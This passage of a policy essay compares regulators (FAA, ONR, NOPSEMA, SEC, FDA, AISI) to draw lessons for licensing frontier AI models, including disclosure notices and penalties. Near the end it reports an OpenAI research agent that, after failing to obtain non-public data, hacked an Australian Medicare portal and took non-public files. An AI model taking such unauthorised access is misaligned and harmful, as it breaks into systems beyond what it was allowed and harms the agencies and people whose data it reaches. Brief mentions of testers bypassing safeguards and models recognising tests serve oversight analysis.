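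On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA estimated in December that, without a repair, the MAX could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let airlines fly the aircraft while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

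That October, an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly, partly because Boeing had spread the information among disconnected groups. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee described minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting that recorded a warning that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had agreed with the plan to avoid the extra work and training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents with such authority said they perceived undue pressure.

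The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled several of their own specialists, who thought the cables controlling the MAX's rudder needed better protection from fragments of a broken engine. The managers sided with Boeing, which resisted a late redesign. This is an example of the commitment problem. Better information would not have solved it, because the FAA's specialists already knew about the cables.

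The FAA had certified many safe aircraft through delegation, so delegation can't be the whole explanation. It became dangerous when the FAA no longer knew enough to decide which certification work to keep for itself.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, including later changes. The FAA may not delegate work on new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. It must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with them. The act also bars the FAA from tying staff bonuses to meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

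Another provision barred the FAA from certifying aircraft without modern crew-alerting systems after 27 December 2022. Two new versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, and Boeing's chief executive suggested the company might cancel one. Congress waived the deadline that month in exchange for other safety improvements. The compromise may have been sensible, but it gives the next manufacturer reason to doubt that Congress would refuse a similar waiver.

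### Hold points in nuclear regulation

British nuclear regulators deal with the commitment problem by deciding earlier. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) defines a hold point as a stage in a project that the operator may not pass until ONR releases it. ONR sometimes places hold points on construction and on testing without nuclear material, although neither poses an immediate nuclear hazard, because an operator that pours concrete in the wrong place may rule out a safer design, then argue that the change would cost too much.

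Many hold points rest on the operator's own procedures and have no legal force. They work because ONR can fall back on its powers under the site licence, and disobeying a requirement made under those powers is a criminal offence. When ONR specifies a hold point, it also agrees the criteria for releasing it. It typically advises operators to allow three months and to schedule their submissions so that the project doesn't have to wait for ONR. An operator that follows this advice has less reason to complain about a delay.

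ONR also warns its inspectors about getting involved too early. Frequent meetings can weaken inspectors' independence and lead an operator to assume that the inspectors have accepted an immature draft. When a proposed decision is exceptionally contentious, the official in charge asks other senior inspectors whether they support it. They reply in writing without conferring, and the decision goes ahead only if they all support it or resolve their differences.

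An AI regulator could set hold points before the largest training runs, before a developer gives a new model access to sensitive systems, and before release. OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation during training resembles the first of these, except that OpenAI, rather than a regulator, would decide whether to proceed. Developers might split a large change into many small updates to avoid review. Nuclear operators can do this too, so ONR advises inspectors to sample the work that operators classify as minor.

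Hold points are expensive. A British government taskforce concluded in November 2025 that overly complex regulation had helped make Britain the most expensive country in which to build nuclear power. For an AI developer, a three-month delay could take up a large part of a model's commercial life. This is a good reason to have few hold points and enough staff to release them quickly, but reviewing a finished model the week before launch costs even more if the regulator finds a problem.

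### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. The government can inspect the model during this period, but the end of the period is not a hold point, because the developer may then proceed. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly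 does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to stop two models. It told Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the decision to an Amazon researcher's warning about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive passed on. Reddie notes that it is unsettled whether export controls cover access to a model that stays on American servers.

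Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter did not explain the concern in any detail. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company said the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, officials could have objected before release, but they acted only when, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had the model. Anthropic also said it supported a power to block unsafe releases if Congress set out a fair and transparent process.

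Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American firms and agencies use Mythos 5 from 26 June. He withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day. Meanwhile, OpenAI had confirmed that it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, a restriction that Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes to pressure from the administration.

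### Was it licensing?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had created a licensing regime in all but name. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials granting licences, knew how to get one. He expected that officials without a standard would answer "no" whenever a developer asked to release a model to the public. He also argued that developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months, so every week of delay is expensive, and that they can improve safeguards only by watching the public use their models. Ball agreed that the risks were serious. He wrote that he was not giving OpenAI's views, but the company had a model waiting for wider release at the time.

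The government's account is different. The order calls the scheme voluntary, and Commerce restricted Anthropic's models under export-control law, citing national security. When the restrictions ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. On this account, Commerce dealt with a specific danger and lifted the restrictions once it was satisfied.

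Ball's prediction that every answer would be "no" was proved wrong within days. He was more persuasive about the missing criteria, because Lutnick did not say in his announcement what had to be shown about Fable 5 or what had changed since 12 June. A developer that needs officials' agreement before it can sell a model widely is much like a licence applicant, whatever the order calls it. Still, two cases in one month are weak evidence of a settled regime.

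The FAA had detailed standards and clear legal powers, but lacked the knowledge and sometimes the will to use them. The American government's problem in June was almost the reverse. It was plainly willing to stop a model, but its legal basis for doing so was uncertain and it had no published standard, so outsiders learned little from its approval of Fable 5.

### What has changed since June

The administration had finalised its voluntary framework by early August, but an official gave CBS News no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and lists which models it covers and who is allowed to see it among the unknowns. Officials now have some kind of standard, which weakens part of Ball's complaint, but the public can't check whether they follow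 it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, act as outside assessors, while agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

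Staffing has improved less. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, got a new director in April but lost him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Ball cites reports that a stop-work order barred CAISI staff from even contacting other agencies for much of the spring.

By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. The centre still does some technical work. In October Scale AI released 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI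 partnership*.

The government has also asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that politics will affect its findings. The critics can cite a precedent in Lord Cullen's recommendation to move offshore safety away from Britain's Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production. A testing body that reports to the people in charge of promoting American leadership in AI will have a similar conflict of interest.

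### Signs that a regulator can no longer refuse

A regulator can keep its legal power to refuse long after it has lost the practical ability. Several signs are visible from inside the agency, and some from outside:

- Officials cannot name a test result that would make them refuse.
- The developer announces a release date before submitting its safety case, and the regulator plans its review around that date.
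- Nobody at the regulator could explain the riskiest part of the system without calling the developer.
- Managers overrule specialists without giving a technical reason in writing.
- Staff need more signatures to refuse a case than to accept it.
- Serious faults regularly turn into promises to fix something after release.
- Officials' bonuses or careers depend on finishing reviews on time, or on the industry's growth.
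- The regulator has no plan for what customers would do if it said no.

A record without refusals is harder to interpret. A regulator that would refuse one case in five still has a 41% chance of accepting the first four it sees. Developers who expect a strict review may also fix their models before applying, or withdraw weak applications. It is more useful to ask officials what the last few developers had to change, or how long they had to wait, to avoid a refusal.

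## Telling the public what was accepted

A regulator that accepts a safety case has to announce the decision, and other people will base their own decisions on the announcement. Most of them will learn only that the model has official permission. They are unlikely to find out which claims the regulator did not review or which uses the permission does not cover.

### What other people stop checking

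A hospital that buys access to an accepted model may decide not to test it on its own cases, even if the safety case was about biological weapons and nobody assessed the model's medical advice. Investors may stop asking what would happen to the developer's revenue if the permission ended. An insurer may base its premium on the acceptance instead of asking for incident logs, and so never make the separate assessment that Weil wants from insurers. Regulators abroad may allow the model without reviewing it themselves. Many countries let the 737 MAX fly largely because the FAA had certified it, and European officials examined the design in depth only after the two crashes.

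Relying on a regulator can cancel out the benefit of having one, even though it is often sensible to rely on someone who has seen more of the evidence. Suppose customers' own checks catch half of all dangerous faults, so without a regulator 50 out of 100 get through. If a regulator catches 40 of the 100 before release, customers who keep checking catch 30 of the remaining 60. If they stop checking because the regulator has accepted the model, all 60 get through, 10 more than with no regulator. In this example, the regulator has to catch more than half of the faults itself before customers can safely stop checking.

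Relying on another country's regulator is riskier still, because its review may be secret. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, has no legal power to make developers share their models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to ITPro, a senior American official called this the policy for every new frontier model. AISI regained access after 17 days. The Americans had not published their framework, so a British company could not have known what a completed American review covered.

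### Laws against claiming approval

Officials have tried several ways of stopping people from mistaking a permission for an endorsement.

| | Who has to make the statement | Where it appears | If a company contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC legend on new securities | The company selling them | The cover of the prospectus | It commits a crime |
| FDA rule on cleared medical devices | Nobody, but companies may not imply approval | Nowhere | The device counts as misbranded |
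| Disclaimer on dietary supplements | The manufacturer | The package | The FDA can treat the product as an unapproved drug |
| AISI's statements about its tests | AISI itself | Its own publications | No specific penalty |

The SEC's legend is the strictest. Companies that offer securities to the public must give buyers a prospectus, and the SEC reviews its disclosures without judging whether the investment is a good one. *The SEC Warns Prospective Investors to Beware*, by the American law firm Olshan, explains that the SEC does not approve these filings but declares them "effective". The rule's text, reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles, requires a notice on the front cover saying that no federal or state securities commission has approved the securities or vouched for the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. For Illinois's own version of the notice, the Illinois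 General Assembly's *Statement Required in Prospectuses* specifies boldface capitals in at least 10-point type.

Many buyers probably skip the legend, but it is still useful. A salesman who tells a customer that the SEC has approved his shares can't claim ignorance when the disclaimer is printed on the cover of his own prospectus. SB 813's non-endorsement clauses are much weaker, because they put the disclaimer on a government website and create no penalty for contradicting it.

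The FDA's rule covers medical devices that reach the market by the quicker route at issue in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, which the FDA calls clearance. Under section 807.97 of its regulations, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A company that creates the impression of official approval has misbranded its product, according to the text in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*. The FDA enforces this rule with warning letters. *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), by the law firm Goodwin, uses those letters to caution companies against describing a cleared or merely registered device as approved.

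For many years American law went further and barred manufacturers from mentioning a device's FDA approval in labels or advertisements. Congress repealed that ban in 1997, as FDA's *Labeling Requirements Misbranding* notes. A similar ban for AI would be easy to enforce, and customers would lose little where acceptance is compulsory, since every model on the market would have been accepted. But it would stop developers from telling customers what the permission excludes. A better rule would let developers mention acceptance only if they also show the regulator's own summary of the decision.

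### A disclaimer that most people ignore

Laws of this kind can punish a false claim, but a customer may assume that a product has official approval even when nobody has claimed it. The American disclaimer on dietary supplements is meant to correct that assumption. Since 1994 manufacturers have been able to advertise a supplement's effects on the body without first proving them to the FDA. In return, they have to print "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" on the package and add that the product is not meant to treat or prevent any disease.

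In 2015 researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reviewed 11 studies of how consumers respond to this disclaimer. People who saw it rated a supplement's safety about the same as people who did not, according to the trade magazine MM+M. Many dismissed it as a way for the company to protect itself from lawsuits. FDA approval, however, did make people think a product was safer. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* adds that many consumers wrongly believed the government vouched for supplements. So FDA approval seems to influence people much more than a disclaimer does.

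The disclaimer is also easy to miss. In *A content analysis of marketing on the packages of dietary supplements*, Hua, Granger and colleagues (2021) examined products sold for weight loss and muscle building and never found an FDA disclaimer or warning on the front of the package. Packages with disclaimers and warnings carried more marketing claims on average, so the disclaimer competes for attention with the advertising it is supposed to correct. This does not show that disclaimers encourage such claims, since the law requires the disclaimer only where a manufacturer makes certain claims. EMJ's *Supplement Labels Overstate Heart Health Benefits* reports a large survey in which vague phrases such as "heart health" led people to believe that supplements could prevent or treat serious illness.

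Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, reached a harsher conclusion about government-mandated disclaimers in general. They reviewed 18 experiments, of which 15 measured people's perceptions, attitudes or decisions, and found the messages useless or harmful in all 15. They also ran an experiment for a Florida court case, in which 317 people saw advertisements for two dentists who offered implants, only one of whom had credentials in implant dentistry. People who also saw the state's disclaimer were more likely to recommend the dentist without credentials. This doesn't prove that every disclaimer backfires, and a message about a dentist's credentials differs from one about a regulator's review, but a regulator can't assume that a disclaimer is harmless.

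### Explaining what is unknown

A buyer who reads the supplement disclaimer learns that the FDA has not evaluated a claim, but learns nothing about the product and may not know what the FDA would have checked. Explaining what is unknown about the product gives the buyer something to act on, and a large experiment suggests that short explanations can work.

In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, doctors who studied how people understand medical evidence, published a randomised trial with nearly 3,000 American adults. They first asked participants what FDA approval means. About 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Woloshin told CBS News that people with these beliefs may benefit less from a drug than they expect, or expose themselves to more harm.

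Each participant then made two imaginary choices. One was between two cholesterol drugs, of which only one had been shown to reduce heart attacks. The other was between two heartburn drugs, one newly approved and one approved eight years earlier. For each choice, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- The control group got no explanation.
- The second group got a short explanation. For cholesterol, it was that a drug which improves a test result does not always improve patients' health. For heartburn, it was that establishing a new drug's safety takes time.
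- The third group got the same explanation plus advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks, or for one with a longer record.

In the control group, 59% chose the cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks, compared with 71% in each of the other two groups, according to the abstract quoted by Global Family Doctor. For heartburn, 34% of the control group chose the older drug, compared with 53% in each of the other groups. Adding advice to the explanation therefore had no further effect on these choices, which is useful for a regulator that wants to inform people without telling them what to buy.

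These effects are useful but limited. After reading the explanation, 29% still chose the cholesterol drug with weaker evidence, and almost half still preferred the new heartburn drug. Participants also chose immediately after reading, with no advertisement or salesman to sway them. The trial did not compare explanations with disclaimers, so the contrast with the supplement studies is only suggestive.

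People understand approval in different ways. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* reports interviews with American cancer patients. Almost all of them knew that the FDA approves drugs, but few knew that it has different routes to approval. Many took approval to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which is close to what the FDA decides. Others assumed that an approved drug was better than the standard treatment, though the FDA does not generally require this.

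Research on AI labels has mostly looked at whether they increase trust. In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about certification labels for AI, and found that a label could make people more willing to trust and use a system, whether the stakes were low or high. This result doesn't show whether people trusted the systems for the right reasons or knew what the certifier had checked.

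*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review of drug information, finds that stating statistical uncertainty may slightly reduce trust in a particular number but need not reduce trust in the organisation that gives it. This finding is relevant to officials, who sometimes worry that admitting doubt will make the public trust them less.

Admitting doubt early may also help if the regulator later has to change its mind. Mendoza and D’Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Randomized controlled trial*, gave 596 people hypothetical health advice and then new advice that contradicted it. Half were shown how uncertain the first advice was. Among people initially inclined to reject the final advice, those who had seen the uncertainty had 1.6 times the odds of agreeing with it more strongly. Among people already inclined to accept it, the odds were 46% lower, although that result could be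 due to chance. An AI regulator has most to gain from persuading the first group, because customers who have built a business on an accepted model won't want to hear that the regulator has found a problem.

### What Britain's AI Security Institute says about its tests

AISI has been unusually careful to avoid endorsing the models it tests. In a February 2024 account of its methods, published when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive and did not aim to designate any system as "safe" (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy and took no responsibility for their decisions to release models. It also described itself as a "secondary check" and not a regulator. In a post marking its first anniversary, by which time it had tested 16 models, it added that its tests were not "government safety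 certificates".

These statements protect AISI, but they also have a scientific basis. AISI has since written that the science is too new for outside evaluations to work as certification. For example, results can depend heavily on how much the tester spends. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

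Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that AISI declined to name the models covered in its early publications or the companies that made them. This made endorsement almost impossible, because no company could advertise a good result, but it also left customers unable to tell which models had done badly. A regulator that accepts a named developer's safety case can't keep the developer anonymous.

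Ministers have been less careful than AISI. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon "to help keep people safe", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not claim that the models were safe, but far more people will hear a minister than read a page about methods, and some will conclude that a tested model is safe. The government did better in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced AISI's report on trends in AI. There it praised a 40-fold increase in the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards, but also admitted that they could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

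*Safety first?*, published in 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a different complaint. It argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. It called for tests of systems in the settings where people use them, and for legal powers in place of voluntary access. AISI can accept this criticism without changing its disclaimers, which are accurate about the tests it runs. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants better evidence, so more accurate disclaimers would not satisfy it.

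### A decision notice for a fictional model

An AI regulator could publish a notice like this one, about 120 words long, each time it accepts a safety case. The model, the companies and the regulator are fictional.

| Larkspur 2 | Permission to sell access |
|---|---|
| Decision | The AI Authority accepts Orrin Labs' safety case. It does not certify that Larkspur 2 is safe. Orrin remains responsible. |
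| Permitted use | Text access for registered businesses through Orrin's servers. |
| Reviewed | Orrin's evidence that the model cannot help beginners make biological weapons. Authority staff checked 14 of 60 claims. Kestrel Testing, which the Authority chose, repeated two of nine tests. |
| Not checked | Cyberattacks, medical advice, use by children, or versions connected to other software. |
| Remaining doubts | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Testers had four weeks; attackers may take longer. |
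| Expires | 31 March 2028, or when Orrin retrains the model or gives it new tools. |

The decision comes first because many people will read nothing else. Journalists often work from a regulator's announcement, and speakers at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Characterizing and Communicating Uncertainty in the Assessment of Benefits and Risks* (2014) noted that the FDA's press releases are often the media's main source. The disclaimer of endorsement is one short sentence because the evidence gives little reason to think a longer one would achieve more. It is mainly there for lawyers, and to make it harder for Orrin's sales staff to claim more than the regulator accepted.

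The line on permitted use lets a customer check whether the permission covers its plans. A bank that wants to connect Larkspur 2 to its payment system can see that the permission does not cover that use.

The numbers in the next line show how much of the case the regulator examined. "Authority staff reviewed the evidence" would also be true, but readers would probably think the staff had checked everything. Readers also need the totals. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes an advertisement claiming that the drug Lipitor cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. The risk over four years was less than 3% without the drug, so Lipitor prevented a stroke in only about one patient in 77. The notice also names the assessor and states who chose it, because readers may reasonably trust an assessor less if Orrin picked it.

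The line on what nobody checked is probably the most useful one for customers, since it lists the checks they still have to do or pay for. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* suggests showing gaps in the evidence, even as empty cells in a table. The list has to stay short, though. Schwartz and Woloshin criticise an advertisement for the antipsychotic Abilify that placed a severe inability to keep still in the same list as headache and nausea. If the notice listed forty untested uses, a hospital might overlook that medical advice was one of them.

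The next line of the notice contains two kinds of doubt. Schwartz and Woloshin's slides on new drugs, *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, separate the standard uncertainty that applies to every new drug from extra uncertainty about a particular one. The possibility that a model recognises tests is a standard doubt about frontier models, while the doubt arising from the four weeks of testing is specific to Larkspur 2. If a regulator printed only standard doubts, people would soon ignore its notice as they do the supplement disclaimer.

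The regulator should write this line itself, because companies tend to leave out doubts when they describe their own products. Pharmaceutical companies write the labels for their drugs and the FDA approves the text. Schwartz and Woloshin found that the label for a high dose of the dementia drug Aricept omitted the fact that the FDA's medical and statistical reviewers had advised against approving it. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* concludes that official information on new cancer drugs in Europe's regulatory system also leaves out important gaps in the evidence. If a specialist at the AI Authority opposed accepting Larkspur 2, the notice should include the disagreement and the reason for it.

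The last line states when the permission expires and which changes would end it sooner. Customers can put the expiry date in their contracts so that a supplier can't keep charging them after its permission lapses.

One-page summaries like this have worked for medicines. In a 2009 trial, Schwartz and Woloshin showed people advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Some saw the usual small print, while others saw a "drug facts box" instead, a table that gave numbers for the benefits and side effects. Of those who saw the box, 68% chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of the others. The researchers later co-founded a company, Informulary, to produce such boxes. An AI notice can't give equally solid numbers, because nobody has measured how often Larkspur 2 would help someone build a weapon.

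A regulator should therefore test its notice before using it. It could show half of a group of business customers the full notice and the other half a single line announcing the acceptance, then ask everyone what the regulator had checked and which checks they would still do themselves. With about 250 people in each half, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 12-point difference for the cholesterol drugs. It would cost little compared with reviewing one safety case.

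### Trade secrets and dangerous details

The notice contains nothing that would help a competitor copy Larkspur 2, but the documents behind it are more sensitive. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and it publishes only some of its findings. If a regulator published its test questions about viruses, for example, the developer could train the next model to fail them.

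However, secrecy makes a regulator's work hard to judge, and a developer may describe an embarrassing fact as a trade secret. For example, customers would care a lot about how many times the developer ran a test, but the number would be of little use to competitors. The regulator could publish its full reasons, let the developer propose redactions, and require an explanation for each. SB 813 already requires IVOs to explain the redactions in their reports, as far as confidentiality allows.

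Regulators need to publish a short notice as well as their full reasons. The FDA's reviews of new drugs are public and contain the main data on benefits and harms, but Schwartz and Woloshin call them "practically inaccessible" because they typically run to hundreds of badly organised pages. The short notice is for customers and journalists, and the full reasons are for researchers who want to check it. Insurers and foreign regulators could see the unredacted reasons under a confidentiality agreement, since they can act on details that would be dangerous to publish.

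The hardest doubts to disclose are those that would help an attacker. Suppose Kestrel found a way round Larkspur 2's safeguards that Orrin has only partly closed. Publishing the method would be reckless, but leaving the problem out of the notice would mislead every customer. The regulator could keep the method confidential and write only that skilled users can sometimes get past the safeguards. Attackers would learn little from this, because AISI has already said much the same about every system it has tested. If even a general description of a doubt would be too dangerous to publish, the regulator should probably have refused the case.

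## Checking after permission and withdrawing it

Orrin Labs has permission to sell access to Larkspur 2 until March 2028. While the AI Authority was reading the safety case, Orrin had a strong reason to keep its monitoring well staffed. After acceptance, keeping the staff costs as much as before, but nobody outside the company can see whether they are still there. This creates moral hazard, because a safety case mostly describes what a developer will do after acceptance, when it no longer has to persuade anyone.

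After giving permission, a regulator can use conditions, inspections, incident reports, revision after a material change, expiry and suspension. Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), has powers resembling most of these and describes them in detail.

### Making the safety case binding

A condition is a requirement that the regulator adds to its permission, for example that Orrin must hire ten more people to monitor the model by June. NOPSEMA rarely uses conditions. Its *Safety Case Assessment* (2025) allows them only in exceptional circumstances and with the chief executive's agreement. If assessors can't accept a case without conditions, NOPSEMA treats that as a sign of a poor case and prefers to reject it. This policy is sensible, because an operator that is allowed to start work before making an improvement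 can argue about it later.

NOPSEMA can manage without conditions because Australian law makes the safety case binding. An operator may carry out only the activities in its accepted case, and commits an offence if it does so in a way that contradicts the case, as NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) explains. A promise to test the fire pumps every month therefore becomes a legal duty once NOPSEMA accepts the case. An AI statute would need a similar rule, or the regulator would have to copy every important promise into a condition.

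The drawback is that developers will promise less. A developer may write "Staff investigate serious alerts promptly", which is almost impossible to breach, rather than "A trained person opens every serious alert within 15 minutes, day and night", which is easy to check. The regulator has to insist on the second wording before it accepts the case, because the developer has no reason to agree to it afterwards.

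A binding case also needs an exception for emergencies. Suppose attackers find a way round Larkspur 2's safeguards, and the only quick fix is to switch off a monitor that the safety case describes. NOPSEMA can consent in writing to a departure from the case if the departure creates no significant new risk and does not significantly increase an existing one. It refuses consent if the operator could have planned the change.

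### Inspecting against the accepted case

NOPSEMA's assessors generally assume that what an operator writes in its safety case is correct, so inspectors have to check whether it is. Their best guide is the case and the doubts that came up during its review. When Britain introduced safety cases in the 1990s, HSE's reviewers drew up topics for inspectors to follow up at working installations. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) lists some of them, including progress on promised improvements, the quality of internal audits and tests of emergency arrangements.

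An inspector could check a good deal of Orrin's case in a day:

- Ask for last month's serious alerts and the time at which someone opened each one.
- Compare the night rota with the number of staff in the safety case.
- Send the model a harmless request designed to set off an alert, and see who responds.
- Check that customers are using the version that Orrin tested.

The planted request is the hardest of these to prepare for, as long as Orrin doesn't know when it is coming.

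### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose Orrin would save 20 million by letting its safeguards lapse, and inspectors would catch the lapse 10% of the time. To deter Orrin, a tenth of the penalty must exceed 20 million, so the penalty must exceed 200 million. If inspectors caught half of all lapses, a penalty above 40 million would be enough.

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, including for a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Even if the state caught every lapse, a developer that saved $20 million by not following its framework and paid one maximum fine would be $19 million ahead. If the chance of detection were 10%, a court would have to count more than 200 separate violations for the fines to deter the developer.

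The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion, which would deter the lapse even if inspectors had only a 2% chance of catching it. But regulators do not always impose the maximum. If the company expected to be fined only a tenth of that, $120 million, the lapse would be profitable again even with a 10% chance of detection. The maximum is also below $200 million for any company with less than about $6.7 billion in revenue.

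The company may also lose customers over the scandal. If 2% of them left, its $40 billion in annual revenue would fall by about $800 million. Customers are most likely to leave if the lapse endangered them. They may not care enough to leave over a weakness in safeguards against biological weapons if it doesn't put them in danger.

Losing permission can cost more than either. A model that brings in a tenth of the company's revenue earns about $333 million a month, so even a month's suspension might deter the lapse. But a developer will discount this threat if the regulator seldom carries it out. If one in ten of the lapses that inspectors catch leads to a month's suspension, the threat adds only about $33 million to the expected penalty. California can't make this threat under SB 53, because it doesn't grant developers permission in the first place.

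The Australian offshore regime also depends on its power to stop work. The civil penalty for breaching an accepted safety case is 1,000 penalty units (A$330,000 at 2025 values), and courts can generally fine a company up to five times as much. A large platform can produce oil worth that much in a day or two.

### The Medicare breach

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so a regulator learns of most problems from the developer, and may learn late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of public ones, was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of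 e-mails and messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the e-mail | 84 |
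| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese was nevertheless "deeply disappointed" by the delay and wanted investigators to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

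OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail. He told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies victims even when it has only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that the company had begun monitoring models in real time during training tests and had reported a more recent hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

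Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government did not publish the review's findings. The recommendation on incident reports is weaker than some headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review as recommending that the government "consider" mandatory reports with a deadline.

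OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the breach itself. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news story, states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not tested that conclusion.

### What a reporting deadline can fix

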